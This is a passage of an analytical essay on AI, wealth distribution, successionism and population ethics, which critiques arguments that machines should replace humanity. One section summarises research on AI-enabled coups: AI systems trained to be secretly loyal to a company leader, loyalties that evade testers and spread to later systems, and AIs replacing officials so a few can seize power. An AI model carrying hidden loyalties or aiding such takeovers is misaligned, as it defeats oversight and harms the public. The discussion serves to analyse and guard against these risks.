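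Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can appoint a growing number of its directors, up to a majority. Anthropic said in 2023 that the company itself and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of shareholders could enforce the trust agreement. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust may well make Anthropic more careful, but it doesn't owe anybody an income. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that all its co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. That could be a great deal of money, but the co-founders would choose who received it.

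### The Windfall Clause

A contract could make such generosity a legal obligation. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (2019) that AI companies bind themselves in advance to give away part of any profits too large to earn without a fundamental breakthrough in AI. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of gross world product (the total output of the world economy), 1 per cent on the part between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent on the part between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that.

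Their example is a company that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when they assume world product will be $268 trillion in 2010 dollars.

| Part of the profit | Rate | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|
| First $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| $268 billion to $2.68 trillion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| $2.68 trillion to $5 trillion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Total: $5 trillion | 9.8% on average | $488.12 billion |

This comes to about $49 a year for each of ten billion people. It is 0.18 per cent of world product, little more than a third of what people need for land in the earlier example. They would probably have other income, because a company with profits of $5 trillion would take less than 2 per cent of world output. The clause would pay out much more if one company took nearly everything. Even a company whose profits were half of world product would owe about $58 trillion, or $5,800 a person.

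Directors would find the clause easiest to accept while a windfall seemed unlikely. In their example, O'Keefe and colleagues assumed a 1 per cent chance of the profits and discounted future payments at 10 per cent a year, which put the expected cost at about $650 million in today's terms. They argue that American courts would allow this because courts judge a corporate gift by what directors could expect when they made it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) used a mathematical model of an AI race to show that, before a clear leader emerges, a clause can often make every company better off while reducing the danger to society. A company that expects to win has much less reason to sign. As of 2025, none of the leading AI companies had publicly done so.

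Collecting the money could be hard. The company would sign the contract with a "distributor", which would receive the donations and pass them on. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of how the clause would fare in English courts, argues that a company might find it cheaper to break the agreement than to pay. If it did so before the windfall arrived, a judge might consider the lost payments too speculative and award little. The company could also sell its technology to a good-faith buyer who had never signed the agreement. A court normally could not order the company to keep a promise if it received nothing in return, so the student suggests that the distributor give it something in exchange. The student also suggests that companies promise a special class of shares, because courts are more willing to order the transfer of something unique.

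### People outside the countries that collect

Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If somebody builds a superintelligence, she shares the risk of dying, so in fairness she should also share the benefits. She doesn't own the companies, can't vote in the countries that tax them, and wouldn't be a party to a Windfall Clause. The clause could still help her more than a national tax, because taxes mainly benefit the citizens of the state that collects them, as O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) point out in a longer report also called *The Windfall Clause*.

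Her country also couldn't rely on the usual way of catching up. Poor countries have often grown quickly by importing machines and hiring cheap labour to run them, which stops helping once machines do the labour too. Some countries could live on income from minerals or land instead. But foreigners already own much of the developing world's natural wealth, including about half of South Africa's, according to figures Trammell and Patel take from the economist Thomas Piketty.

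For people in her position, whether a rich country gives something or nothing could matter more than anything else about its policy. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so wealthy that 0.1 per cent of its output could give everyone in the world an excellent life. They argue that whether the state gave 0.1 per cent or 10 would matter little, as long as it gave something.

### If a few people took power

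Every protection described so far depends on courts or governments that answer to more than a few people. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group could use AI to escape that accountability. A head of state could use AIs loyal to him personally to replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part in a coup.

The leader of an AI company could do something similar without holding office. He might train military systems to be secretly loyal to him. Testers could miss this loyalty, and the systems could pass it on to later ones they helped build. Or his company might be so far ahead that its best systems could plan strategy, hack networks and design weapons for him before anyone else had comparable systems. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AIs to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check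 them for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions.

These AIs would be aligned with the plotters, so the transition would serve some of the people now alive at the expense of the rest. Better alignment could make the coup more likely to succeed. The plotters would still need a large lead over rival companies and governments with their own AIs, and it is far from certain that they would get one.

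Trammell and Patel think ordinary people could keep some power even after their labour became worthless, because people who can do enough damage can demand a say in how a country is run. They give biological weapons as an example of AI spreading that ability. Kulveit, in a comment on their essay, replied that such weapons mostly endanger other people and would do little harm to a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, a self-interested government would have reason to want fewer people, or to keep them where they could do no harm. His objection is convincing, and it makes voting rights and control of the police more urgent while governments still need people to run.

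A small group that owned everything could keep everyone else alive for a tiny fraction of its income, and many rulers might do so out of kindness, vanity or habit. But the people who depended on them would have no court to appeal to if the payments stopped.

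## Who thinks humanity should give way to machines, and why?

Successionists think machines may rightly run the world even if no humans are left in it. They differ from a small group that would use AI to seize power, because that group would still want some humans, its own members, in charge. Some successionists look forward to machines taking over and others think it can't be avoided, and they disagree about what would make a machine fit to do so.

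### From mind children to worthy successors

Hans Moravec compared humans to the doomed marsupials of South America, but he didn't find the prospect of humans giving way to machines sad. In *Robot* he described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and its best hope for the distant future. He thought people should give these machines every advantage, as parents do for their children, and bow out once they had nothing left to contribute.

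Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on training machines by trial, error and reward, quoted Moravec's advice in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession". Sutton asked why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient, and urged his audience to prepare for succession instead of resisting it. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he described succession as the latest stage in a history of the universe in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, life arose on a planet, and living things are now designing minds.

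In the 1990s the British philosopher Nick Land treated capitalism and AI as more or less a single process, which uses people to build itself and then no longer needs them. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," he wrote in his essay "Meltdown". Unlike Moravec and Sutton, who ask people to be proud of their successors, Land doesn't claim that the outcome would be good for anyone.

In 2022, a similar idea became a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, calls it a "meta-religion" based on faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. He wants people to help by developing AI as fast as possible, and has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The journalist Sigal Samuel quotes both remarks in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

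Samuel also attended a symposium in New York in September 2025, organised by the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, on the "worthy successor". This is his term for an AI so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future. Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it, and asks why people should insist on carrying it if a machine could spread it further. Unlike Verdon, he requires the successor to be conscious, and he has warned that an arms race would probably produce an unworthy one.

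The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Over drinks, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he would be fine with humans not surviving, since AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. Samuel concludes that the view is no longer fringe. That may be true in parts of the industry, but attending the event is weak evidence that someone holds the view. One speaker, former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool, and Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

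### What Page said to Musk

The best-known quarrel over whether machines should succeed humanity was between two friends, Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page. Musk has often said that he helped to found OpenAI because Page called him a "speciesist". Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) explains that the insult meant Musk cared more about the human species than about an AI that might be sentient. Musk repeated the story under oath in April 2026, in the trial of his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding mission (Fortune, 2026).

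Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports Musk's testimony that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived. Musk had an obvious interest in telling it this way. The physicist Max Tegmark, who watched the two men argue at a party, gave a milder account in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. He confirms that Page used the word "speciesist", but says Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and expected things to go well if nobody tried to stop or enslave digital minds. Someone could hold those views and still be horrified by the killing of humans.

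### What Musk meant by a "bootloader"

Eleven years after that quarrel, many people thought Musk had come to agree with Page. In 2014 Musk wrote that it was "increasingly probable" that humanity was just the biological bootloader for digital superintelligence, and that he hoped it was not. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and hands control to the main system. In 2025 he repeated the prediction without saying he hoped it was wrong. On 5 October 2026, he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

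Musk wrote the post in reply to a supporter. Pearl (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* that Musk had just announced he would stop saying "AI" and adopt President Trump's preferred term. The supporter pointed out that Musk had been using that term since 2014.

Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) took the post as an endorsement of successionism. The magazine read it as saying that humanity would fulfil its purpose by building an AI that tramples everyone on its way to the stars. It asked xAI, Musk's AI company, whether successionism was company policy, and got no immediate reply. The philosopher Émile P. Torres collected other reactions in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found it terrifying that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with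 machines. Dean Ball also thought Musk was describing a successor species, though Ball works for OpenAI, which Musk had taken to court.

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) read Musk more gently, as recasting his old warning without giving up his concerns about safety. His later remarks fit this reading better. In a 1 December interview reported in Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026), he said he wanted a future in which both humanity and AI develop. *Тайное общество* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty, reported that he had also attacked an "extinctionist mindset" and called a universe with humanity in it more interesting than one without. But he was criticising people who think the planet would be better off without humans, so this doesn't settle what he thinks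 about machines.

The metaphor is partly why Musk's meaning is unclear. A bootloader stops running once it has finished, but nobody has to delete it. Musk could have meant that humans will lose control, that they will die out, or that he would be satisfied either way. Zvi Mowshowitz had already suggested the third reading in February, concluding in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk would be content as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. Loss of control is the best supported reading, because Musk has predicted it plainly elsewhere. There is much less evidence that he wants anybody to die.

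### Would the machines have better lives?

One argument for succession is that machines could have greater or better experiences than people. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), starts from the premise that if people can give future generations a significantly better world at a comparatively small sacrifice, they have a strong moral reason to do it. He thinks it plausible that people will before long be able to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and psychological traits they choose. Such creatures could have better lives than humans, but they would need resources that humans use. He concludes that humanity should engineer its own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them.

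Shiller's first premise rules out mass murder, because being killed is not a small loss to anyone. Humanity would have to end under his proposal, but it could end gradually if people stopped having children, so nobody now alive would have to die early. Even so, people who wanted children would have to go without, and the last generation would grow old in an emptying world, which many people would consider a very large loss.

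Shiller also assumes that the creatures need this planet. If engineers can give them any body, the creatures can be designed to live in orbit, where they could use nearly all of the Sun's output without taking Earth's share. Humanity could then create these better lives and go on existing. Someone who holds the total view may still want Earth's share, since it could support a great many minds, but most of the benefit Shiller describes doesn't depend on human extinction.

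John Danaher makes a related case in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, but he doesn't call for humanity to give way. He argues that creating artificial offspring could make human lives more meaningful, partly because people care that lives something like their own will continue after they die, a comfort parents usually get without having to die to make room for their children.

### Would anybody be there to enjoy it?

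Machines can't have better lives if they have no experiences. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a society full of economic and technological marvels but with nobody in it who could benefit, which he called "a Disneyland without children". Competition could produce such a society if minds without experiences worked more cheaply than minds with them. If humans had all given way to it, nobody would be left to notice the mistake.

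Some philosophers think silicon could support experience just as well as brain cells. David Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person's behaviour would never change, so if their experience faded or vanished, they would be unable to notice or mention it. Chalmers finds this hard to believe and concludes that the person would stay conscious. If he is right, an accurate copy of a brain would probably be conscious too. But today's AI systems are far from being copies of brains, so the argument applies much less to them.

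Others think a system's material or physical layout affects whether it is conscious. According to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another, and ordinary digital computers would have almost none whatever program they ran. The neuroscientist Anil Seth suspects that consciousness depends on being alive.

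Experts' estimates of the chance that digital minds will exist this century are fairly high but vary a good deal. In early 2025 Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 experts, many of whom work on digital minds. The median respondent put the chance that digital minds are possible in principle at 90 per cent, and the chance that one will exist at 20 per cent by 2030 and 65 per cent by 2100. People who study digital minds may well be more inclined to believe in them, but a larger 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers found similar medians of 25 per cent by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100.

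These figures give the chance that at least one conscious machine will exist somewhere, not the chance that a particular successor would be conscious. A machine could take over the world because it was good at planning, whether or not it felt anything. Asking it wouldn't help much, since a system trained on countless human descriptions of joy and pain can produce more. Anyone who accepts Faggella's standard therefore has a strong reason to wait for a much better test for consciousness. Verdon's faith in intelligence gives no such reason to wait, because an unfeeling machine could satisfy it completely.

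### Does evolution point towards machines?

In Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* (2026), the essayist Ginevra Davis makes an evolutionary case that building superintelligence could be the meaning of human life. A mind that runs on chips can be copied and edited far more easily than a brain. But while carbon compounds can form by themselves in warm water and, given enough time, become living things, chips need somebody to purify the silicon and arrange billions of tiny switches on it. Davis concludes that evolution could reach digital minds only through creatures able to build them, and that "man evolved to mine the silicon".

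She anticipates the objection that evolution has no purposes. A finch's beak is for cracking nuts, she says, although nobody designed it. But beaks have that purpose because finches with suitable beaks ate better and left more chicks. No human ancestor left more children because superintelligence would exist one day. Intelligence spread because it helped people find food, raise children and deal with rivals, so by the same standard, those are its purposes.

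Davis admits that a purpose wouldn't be enough. She borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined people learning that aliens had bred them for food. They would know why they existed, but hardly any would find that a satisfying meaning of life. Her argument therefore needs the superintelligence to be good, and she treats building it as a bet. She thinks that if something really matters in the universe, silicon minds should be able to find it too, and that if nothing does, people lose nothing by building them.

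Both halves of the bet are doubtful. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, a machine might work out exactly what is good and not pursue it. And people could lose a great deal even if the universe had no ultimate point, because a child's life would still matter to the child and her parents. Davis recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar bet in 1996, at 17, when he wrote that a superintelligence would be better placed than any human to discover what is right and to want to bring it about. He later gave up that belief and spent the next two decades warning about the danger of superintelligence.

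Verdon's version relies more on physics than on biology. Early e/acc writing drew on the idea that matter tends to arrange itself into structures that are good at capturing useful energy and turning it into heat. Even if that is correct, we can't infer from it what we should value. For example, a forest fire releases energy much faster than a forest does, but that isn't a reason to start a fire.

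The argument also doesn't imply that existing people would die. Evolution often produces new forms of life without eliminating the old ones. Bacteria, for example, still thrive long after the first animals appeared. If machines were the next step in evolution, humans could still exist afterward.

### If it will happen anyway

Sutton also argues that succession is inevitable. He told Patel that humanity has no government or shared view that could decide how the world should be run, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at human level, and that the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. Musk reached a similar conclusion in a July 2026 interview with The Economist, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us*. He expects humans to lose meaningful control within about ten years and puts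 the chance that AI contributes to their extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. Since he thinks nobody can realistically stop the technology, he would rather keep building it and hope for abundance.

Sutton's last step is doubtful because the most intelligent people rarely run countries, although a machine that exceeded everyone at strategy and persuasion would have a far better chance of gaining power than they do. His first step describes present politics, which could change. After the birth of Dolly the sheep was announced in 1997, many countries banned the cloning of human babies, and nobody is known to have produced one. AI is much more profitable than cloning, so restraint would be harder, but not impossible. The claim that nobody can stop AI development also suits people who are building chip factories, and the more of them believe it, the harder development becomes to stop.

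Even if the forecast is right and machines end up in charge, that doesn't settle whether this is good or what happens to people afterwards. Doctors treat the sick even though everyone will die eventually. If anything, someone convinced that machines will take control should care more about which machines they are and how they will treat people. The forecast is only that humans will lose their dominance, which is no reason to want them dead.

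### Is it a prejudice to prefer humans?

Page's insult draws on a serious argument about animals. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made the term famous by arguing that an animal's pain matters as much as a similar pain in a human. If a machine could suffer, the same reasoning would apply to it, and the fact that it was made of silicon would not be a good reason to hurt it.

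Singer asks people to give equal weight to similar interests, and existing people have a strong interest in staying alive. His principle does not allow a more intelligent being to push a less intelligent one aside, and he criticises people for treating animals that way. Someone who thinks humans should make room for machines because they are smarter is ranking lives by intelligence, which is close to the attitude Singer taught his readers to criticise.

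Bernard Williams rejected the comparison with racism altogether. In his essay "The Human Prejudice", he argued that the universe has no point of view from which humans, or anything else, could be important. People value things from a human point of view because it's the only one they have. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who understand humanity thoroughly and conclude that removing it would make the world better. Williams thought a human who agreed to help them would have made a strange mistake, and that the right question to ask such a person would be "Which side are you on?"

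Singer replied that people have asked the same question in wars and racial conflicts, usually to demand loyalty when they had no reasons left to give. He has a point, since loyalty to humanity couldn't justify torturing a conscious machine for fun. But people facing Williams's aliens would be defending their lives, and self-defence doesn't normally require you to prove you are better than your attacker.

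Samuel takes a position close to Williams's. When somebody says that a more valuable species should replace humans, she asks "more valuable to whom?" She writes that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. This is a good answer to anyone who appeals to the will of the cosmos. It is less decisive against Shiller, because if his artificial creatures were conscious, their lives would be valuable to them too. He could accept Samuel's principle and still say that a world full of them would contain more such value. To answer him, she would need a person-affecting view, which philosophers have debated for decades.

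Equal consideration for machines might still end human dominance. If billions of digital minds could suffer and hope, it would be hard to justify giving humans all the votes and land. That would be a reason to share the world with them, or to decide how to live together before creating so many, but it wouldn't justify anyone's death.

### Why the idea appeals to people who build AI

In his 2025 essay "The Memetics of AI Successionism", Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggests that successionism spreads partly because it eases a conflict felt by people who think of themselves as good and work on AI or admire it, but suspect that it could kill everyone. They could change jobs or try to slow the technology down, but it's easier to adopt a story in which the outcome is fine because the machines are our children, the next stage of evolution, or the latest beneficiaries of moral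 progress. Each story draws on something people already respect, which helps it catch on.

This explanation is plausible, and the remark about the human spirit living on in training data sounds like an example. The explanation can't refute successionism, because people sometimes believe true things for comfortable reasons, and somebody who would rather not worry could just as easily decide that AI will never matter much. But it does suggest caution about treating the growing number of insiders who hold the view as evidence for it, since their agreement may reflect their circumstances more than the strength of the arguments.

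### Do the critics want humanity replaced too?

Torres thinks critics of successionism overlook a bigger problem. Samuel and the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström, in his essay "Those who welcome the end of the human race", write about people who want AI to replace humanity. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres argues that many opponents of successionism also want humanity replaced, but by transformed humans. These opponents are transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, for example by living far longer, raising their intelligence or moving their minds into computers.

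Torres gives several examples. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has argued that people must merge with machines to survive, and signed up with a company that hopes to preserve people's brains so that they can be digitised. Dario Amodei has written that uploaded minds might one day help humanity overcome its physical limits, though he adds that they carry risks. Even Yudkowsky once wondered whether humans are "kind of too sad" in some ways to keep around.

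Torres distinguishes people who want posthumans to replace humanity from those who want the two to coexist, but considers coexistence implausible. Torres argues that ordinary humans would soon disappear because they would use up resources while being useless to the superior posthumans, economically and in every other way. Torres therefore calls the whole movement "pro-extinctionist", while conceding that Amodei would probably never say publicly that the species should die out.

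Transhumanists answer that they want people to live longer. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky described transhumanism as a simpler form of humanism. He argued that if it's good to save a sick child, it's also good to save a healthy 80-year-old from dying of old age, and that this holds at any age. In "Transhumanist Values", Bostrom wrote that everyone should have the chance to become posthuman and the freedom to choose for themselves. Torres quotes Scott Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, which calls for giving scientists the time they need to solve alignment and warns that a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would leave humanity in "permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres takes this as support for a posthuman utopia, but in that passage Alexander doesn't call for anyone to be replaced.

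"Pro-extinctionist" is therefore an unfair name for most of these people, because expecting a policy to have a bad result is different from wanting that result, and here only Torres expects it. Posthumans who were once people would also have parents and friends who stayed as they were, and could leave them Earth while giving up very little. Still, the worry behind the label is reasonable. The refugees in *Accelerando* were free to refuse enhancement but lost their planet, so a promise that enhancement will be voluntary protects people only if those who refuse can keep a place to live.

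The two sides also disagree about what counts as dying. Suppose everyone alive chose to upload, and the last biological human died a century later. If Danny Hillis was right that he could live on in silicon, humanity would have survived in a different form. If he was wrong, everyone would have died, most of them believing they would survive.

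## Can the value of future minds outweigh the interests of people alive now?

Suppose uploading creates new people rather than preserving old ones, the last biological human has died, and the uploads are very happy. Someone who holds the total view could regret the deaths and still think the world had improved, because the uploads' happiness counts as much as the happiness it replaced, and there could be far more of it.

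A formula makes the total view's sum explicit:

$$V=\sum_i w_i$$

Here w is one individual's lifetime wellbeing, positive for a life worth living and negative for a life worse than none, and the sum covers everyone who ever lives. Much of the view's appeal comes from its impartiality about when people live, since a toothache in 2126 will hurt as much as one today. But the formula also makes creating a happy person exactly as good as giving the same amount of wellbeing to someone already alive.

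### A hundred trillion lives a second

In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom estimated how many lives are lost, on this view, while the stars shine on empty space. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars. Computers powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human mind needs perhaps 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could run

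$$\frac{10^{13}\times 10^{42}}{10^{17}}=10^{38}$$

human-like minds at once. If each lived for a century, every century of delay would cost 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. Bostrom also made an estimate that doesn't need conscious computers. With ten billion biological people around each star, a second's delay would still cost about 10¹⁴ lives, or a hundred trillion.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these figures seem to be a reason for haste. If a settled supercluster would flourish for a billion years, raising the chance of settling it by one percentage point is worth ten million years of flourishing. Nobody could bring settlement forward by nearly that much, so on the total view it is better to take whatever time is needed to avoid failure.

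But Bostrom was worried about losing the future, and humanity's successors could have that future without us. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently ruin its potential. Happy machines built on Earth would count as such life, and on the total view, a universe full of them would fulfil that potential.

If each second of delay loses a hundred trillion future lives, all the people now alive count for less than a thousandth of a second. If killing them brought settlement forward by one second without making it less likely to succeed, a strict follower of the total view would have to approve. But an attempt to kill everyone would probably start a war that put the whole future at risk, so the same person would have good reason to oppose it. A secure superintelligence would be at much less risk from a war, and sparing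 people might delay its expansion by several weeks, so on the total view people are safe mainly while they are useful or dangerous.

### What else the total view implies

The philosopher Derek Parfit showed in 1984 that the total view leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that however happy a population is, a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. In *Eigenism* (2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks gives a version with machines, comparing a billion joyful humans with a hundred trillion AIs that only just prefer being switched on to being switched off. If each human has a wellbeing of 100 and each AI 0.01, the humans' total is 100 billion and the AIs' is a trillion.

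A single mind could outweigh the interests of people alive now, just as a crowd could. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains more from any sacrifice than its victims lose, so that maximising total wellbeing would mean sacrificing everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that engineers might be able to build one. They describe "super-beneficiaries", minds that get far more wellbeing than humans do from the same resources. Such minds might think thousands of times faster, so that they had thousands of years of experience in a calendar year. They might also feel stronger pleasures. Evolution had reason to make the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of ever having offspring and no single meal can do as much good, but engineers needn't copy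 that imbalance.

Shulman and Bostrom also count rapid copying as a way to create super-beneficiaries. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that this confuses a single mind whose interests outweigh those of many humans with a crowd of ordinary minds whose combined interests do. The difference matters to anyone who would give up a field to feed a thousand hungry people but not to make one very happy machine even happier.

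Defenders of the total view can reply that people have poor intuitions about large numbers. A hundred trillion lives feels much like a hundred billion, so our revulsion may come from failing to imagine how much good all those small pleasures add up to. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has also proved that no theory of population can satisfy certain short lists of conditions that most people find compelling, so every rival theory has to give up something attractive too.

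The philosopher William MacAskill sees a further problem when minds are easy to copy. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), he argues that, according to almost all existing theories, the best future consists mostly of identical copies of whichever mind produces the most wellbeing per unit of resources. He proposes instead that very similar experiences add less and less value as they multiply, with a limit on the total value of each kind.

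On MacAskill's view, human experience could be worth keeping for variety even in a universe full of blissful machines. But the value lies in kinds of experience rather than particular people, so simulated humans with the same experiences would do just as well. He treats suffering the same way by default. Once enough minds had suffered in one way, another mind suffering that way would make the world almost no worse. He admits that his view's implications for some very bad worlds are hard to accept.

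### Is there any reason to create happy people?

Someone who holds a person-affecting view can reject the astronomical sums outright, because if nobody settles the supercluster, the 10³⁸ possible people never exist and nobody is worse off. In the 1960s and 1970s the philosopher Jan Narveson argued that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, points out that ordinary decisions follow this pattern. Planners who judge whether a safer road is worth building count the lives it will save but ignore those people's descendants, although the descendants' total wellbeing would be much greater.

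Parfit's non-identity problem is the main reason many philosophers still reject simple versions of this view. Suppose a company is going to build a thousand digital minds and has two designs that cost the same. Minds of the first design would have lives barely worth living, and minds of the second would have excellent ones. If the company picks the first, it surely does something wrong, even though the choice makes none of those minds worse off, because otherwise they would never have existed.

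Parfit's own cases were about policies on natural resources. Such policies slowly change who meets whom and when couples conceive, so after a century or two everyone alive owes their existence to the policy. If people can complain only about choices that made them worse off, nobody alive then can complain that their ancestors ruined the climate.

Frick replies by comparing creating people to making promises. You have no reason to make promises just so you can keep them, but you have a reason not to make one you will break. He argues that, similarly, people have no reason to create a life just because it would be happy, but they have a strong reason not to create a miserable one. And if they are going to create somebody anyway, they should choose whoever would have the better life. The company should therefore use the second design if it builds minds at all, but it has no duty to build any.

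This is a good answer to Parfit's problem because it makes the quality of future lives matter without making their number matter. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, consider Frick's account more plausible than earlier ones, though they criticise it. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reject its starting assumption that merely possible people can't be harmed by never existing. But if they could be, contraception would harm a huge number of possible people.

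Another difficulty is that any large population will probably include some miserable people. If their misery counts against creating the population and everyone else's happiness never counts in favour, it seems wrong to have children at all. Pummer avoids this in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* by allowing a future person's happiness to make it permissible to create her, but never a duty. People could then create happy digital minds but would have no duty to do so.

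### How a neutral addition can excuse a loss

The philosopher John Broome found a deeper problem with being neutral about new people. Suppose the people now alive have a total wellbeing of 100, and consider three outcomes:

| Outcome | Existing people | One new digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | does not exist |
| B | 100 | 5 |
| C | 90 | 20 |

If creating a happy mind is neutral, B is no worse than A. B and C contain the same individuals, and C has more total wellbeing, so C seems better than B. C therefore can't be worse than A, because B would then be worse than A too. Moving from A to C takes 10 units from existing people and benefits only somebody who needn't have existed, yet it doesn't make the world worse. By the same reasoning, a much larger loss to existing people wouldn't make the world worse if the new minds were more numerous or happier.

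The best reply is that C is better than B only if the mind is going to exist anyway. When A is also available, nobody has to create the mind, so its gain can't make up for what existing people lose. Frick gives a similar reply to a related puzzle of Parfit's, denying that the comparison between two outcomes must stay the same whatever else people could choose. This means that adding a third option can change how the other two rank, which many philosophers find hard to accept, but it is less objectionable than approving of everyone's death for the sake of one second.

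But even this reply protects people alive now only until the new minds exist. Once they do, as Shulman and Bostrom note, they are as real as anyone else, and the objection to counting them disappears. A company that secretly built a trillion happy minds could demand electricity on their behalf. Someone with a person-affecting view could say that the company should never have built them, but would still have to decide whether to let them die.

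This problem could arise quite soon. Derek Shiller, who once argued for engineering humanity's extinction, now works at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), he expects that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though his range covers several orders of magnitude. He counts systems with traits such as lasting goals, a stable personality and general intelligence, whether or not they have experiences. His figures are therefore a better guide to how many machines will seem to have moral claims than to how many really will.

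Even a fair division of income could then ruin people. Suppose a country of 100 million people shares $2 trillion a year equally, so that each gets $20,000. If a billion digital minds also get equal shares, each share falls to about $1,800, and with ten billion it falls to about $200. A person couldn't live well on that, although a digital mind might. Sharing the money according to how much it would help could be even worse for people, because an amount that keeps a person alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year.

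Shulman and Bostrom suggest limiting how quickly digital minds can multiply, and argue that such limits needn't reflect prejudice against machines. If humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, governments would restrict that too, perhaps by requiring parents to first set aside enough money for each child. If people could copy themselves before an election, the original might have to share a single vote with all the copies.

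### Rights that a larger total cannot override

A surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor and use his organs to save five dying patients. Kant would say this uses the visitor merely as a means. Nozick argued that a society isn't a single person who can accept a loss now for a larger gain later. The visitor loses his only life, and other people benefit. On this view, existing people can have a right to survive no matter how many happier minds their resources could support.

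The ban on using people as a means covers fewer cases than it seems to. The company that takes the power station's electricity from ten people isn't using them, and would gain just as much if they had never lived there. The sky-mapping machine doesn't use its victims either. A right not to be killed covers these cases better, because killing someone violates it whether or not the killer uses them.

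Rising prices are harder to deal with. A landlord who rents a field to a data centre because it pays more than a farmer would has killed nobody, but thousands of such decisions could leave people without food. Even Nozick, a strong believer in property rights, thought that somebody who owned the only water hole in a desert could not charge whatever he liked, even if he had bought it fairly and the others had dried up by bad luck. The same limit would apply to machines or their owners if they held nearly all the fertile land.

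Many people who believe in rights think rights have limits. It may be acceptable to break into a house, or even to kill an innocent person, if that is the only way to save a whole city. A critic can say that 10³⁸ lives would exceed any reasonable limit. But the people in the city will die if nobody helps, while the 10³⁸ won't be born. Someone who accepts Frick's asymmetry can therefore make an exception for the city without making one for the supercluster. A believer in rights who rejects the asymmetry will find it much harder to answer the critic.

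### Keeping what already exists

G. A. Cohen, an Oxford political philosopher best known as a Marxist, defended a kind of conservatism near the end of his life. He argued that if something valuable exists, we have a reason to keep it even when destroying it would let us make something better. A museum shouldn't pulp a good drawing to make paper for two slightly better ones. His argument doesn't depend on humans being special, so if digital minds had come first, it would give them a reason not to replace themselves with us.

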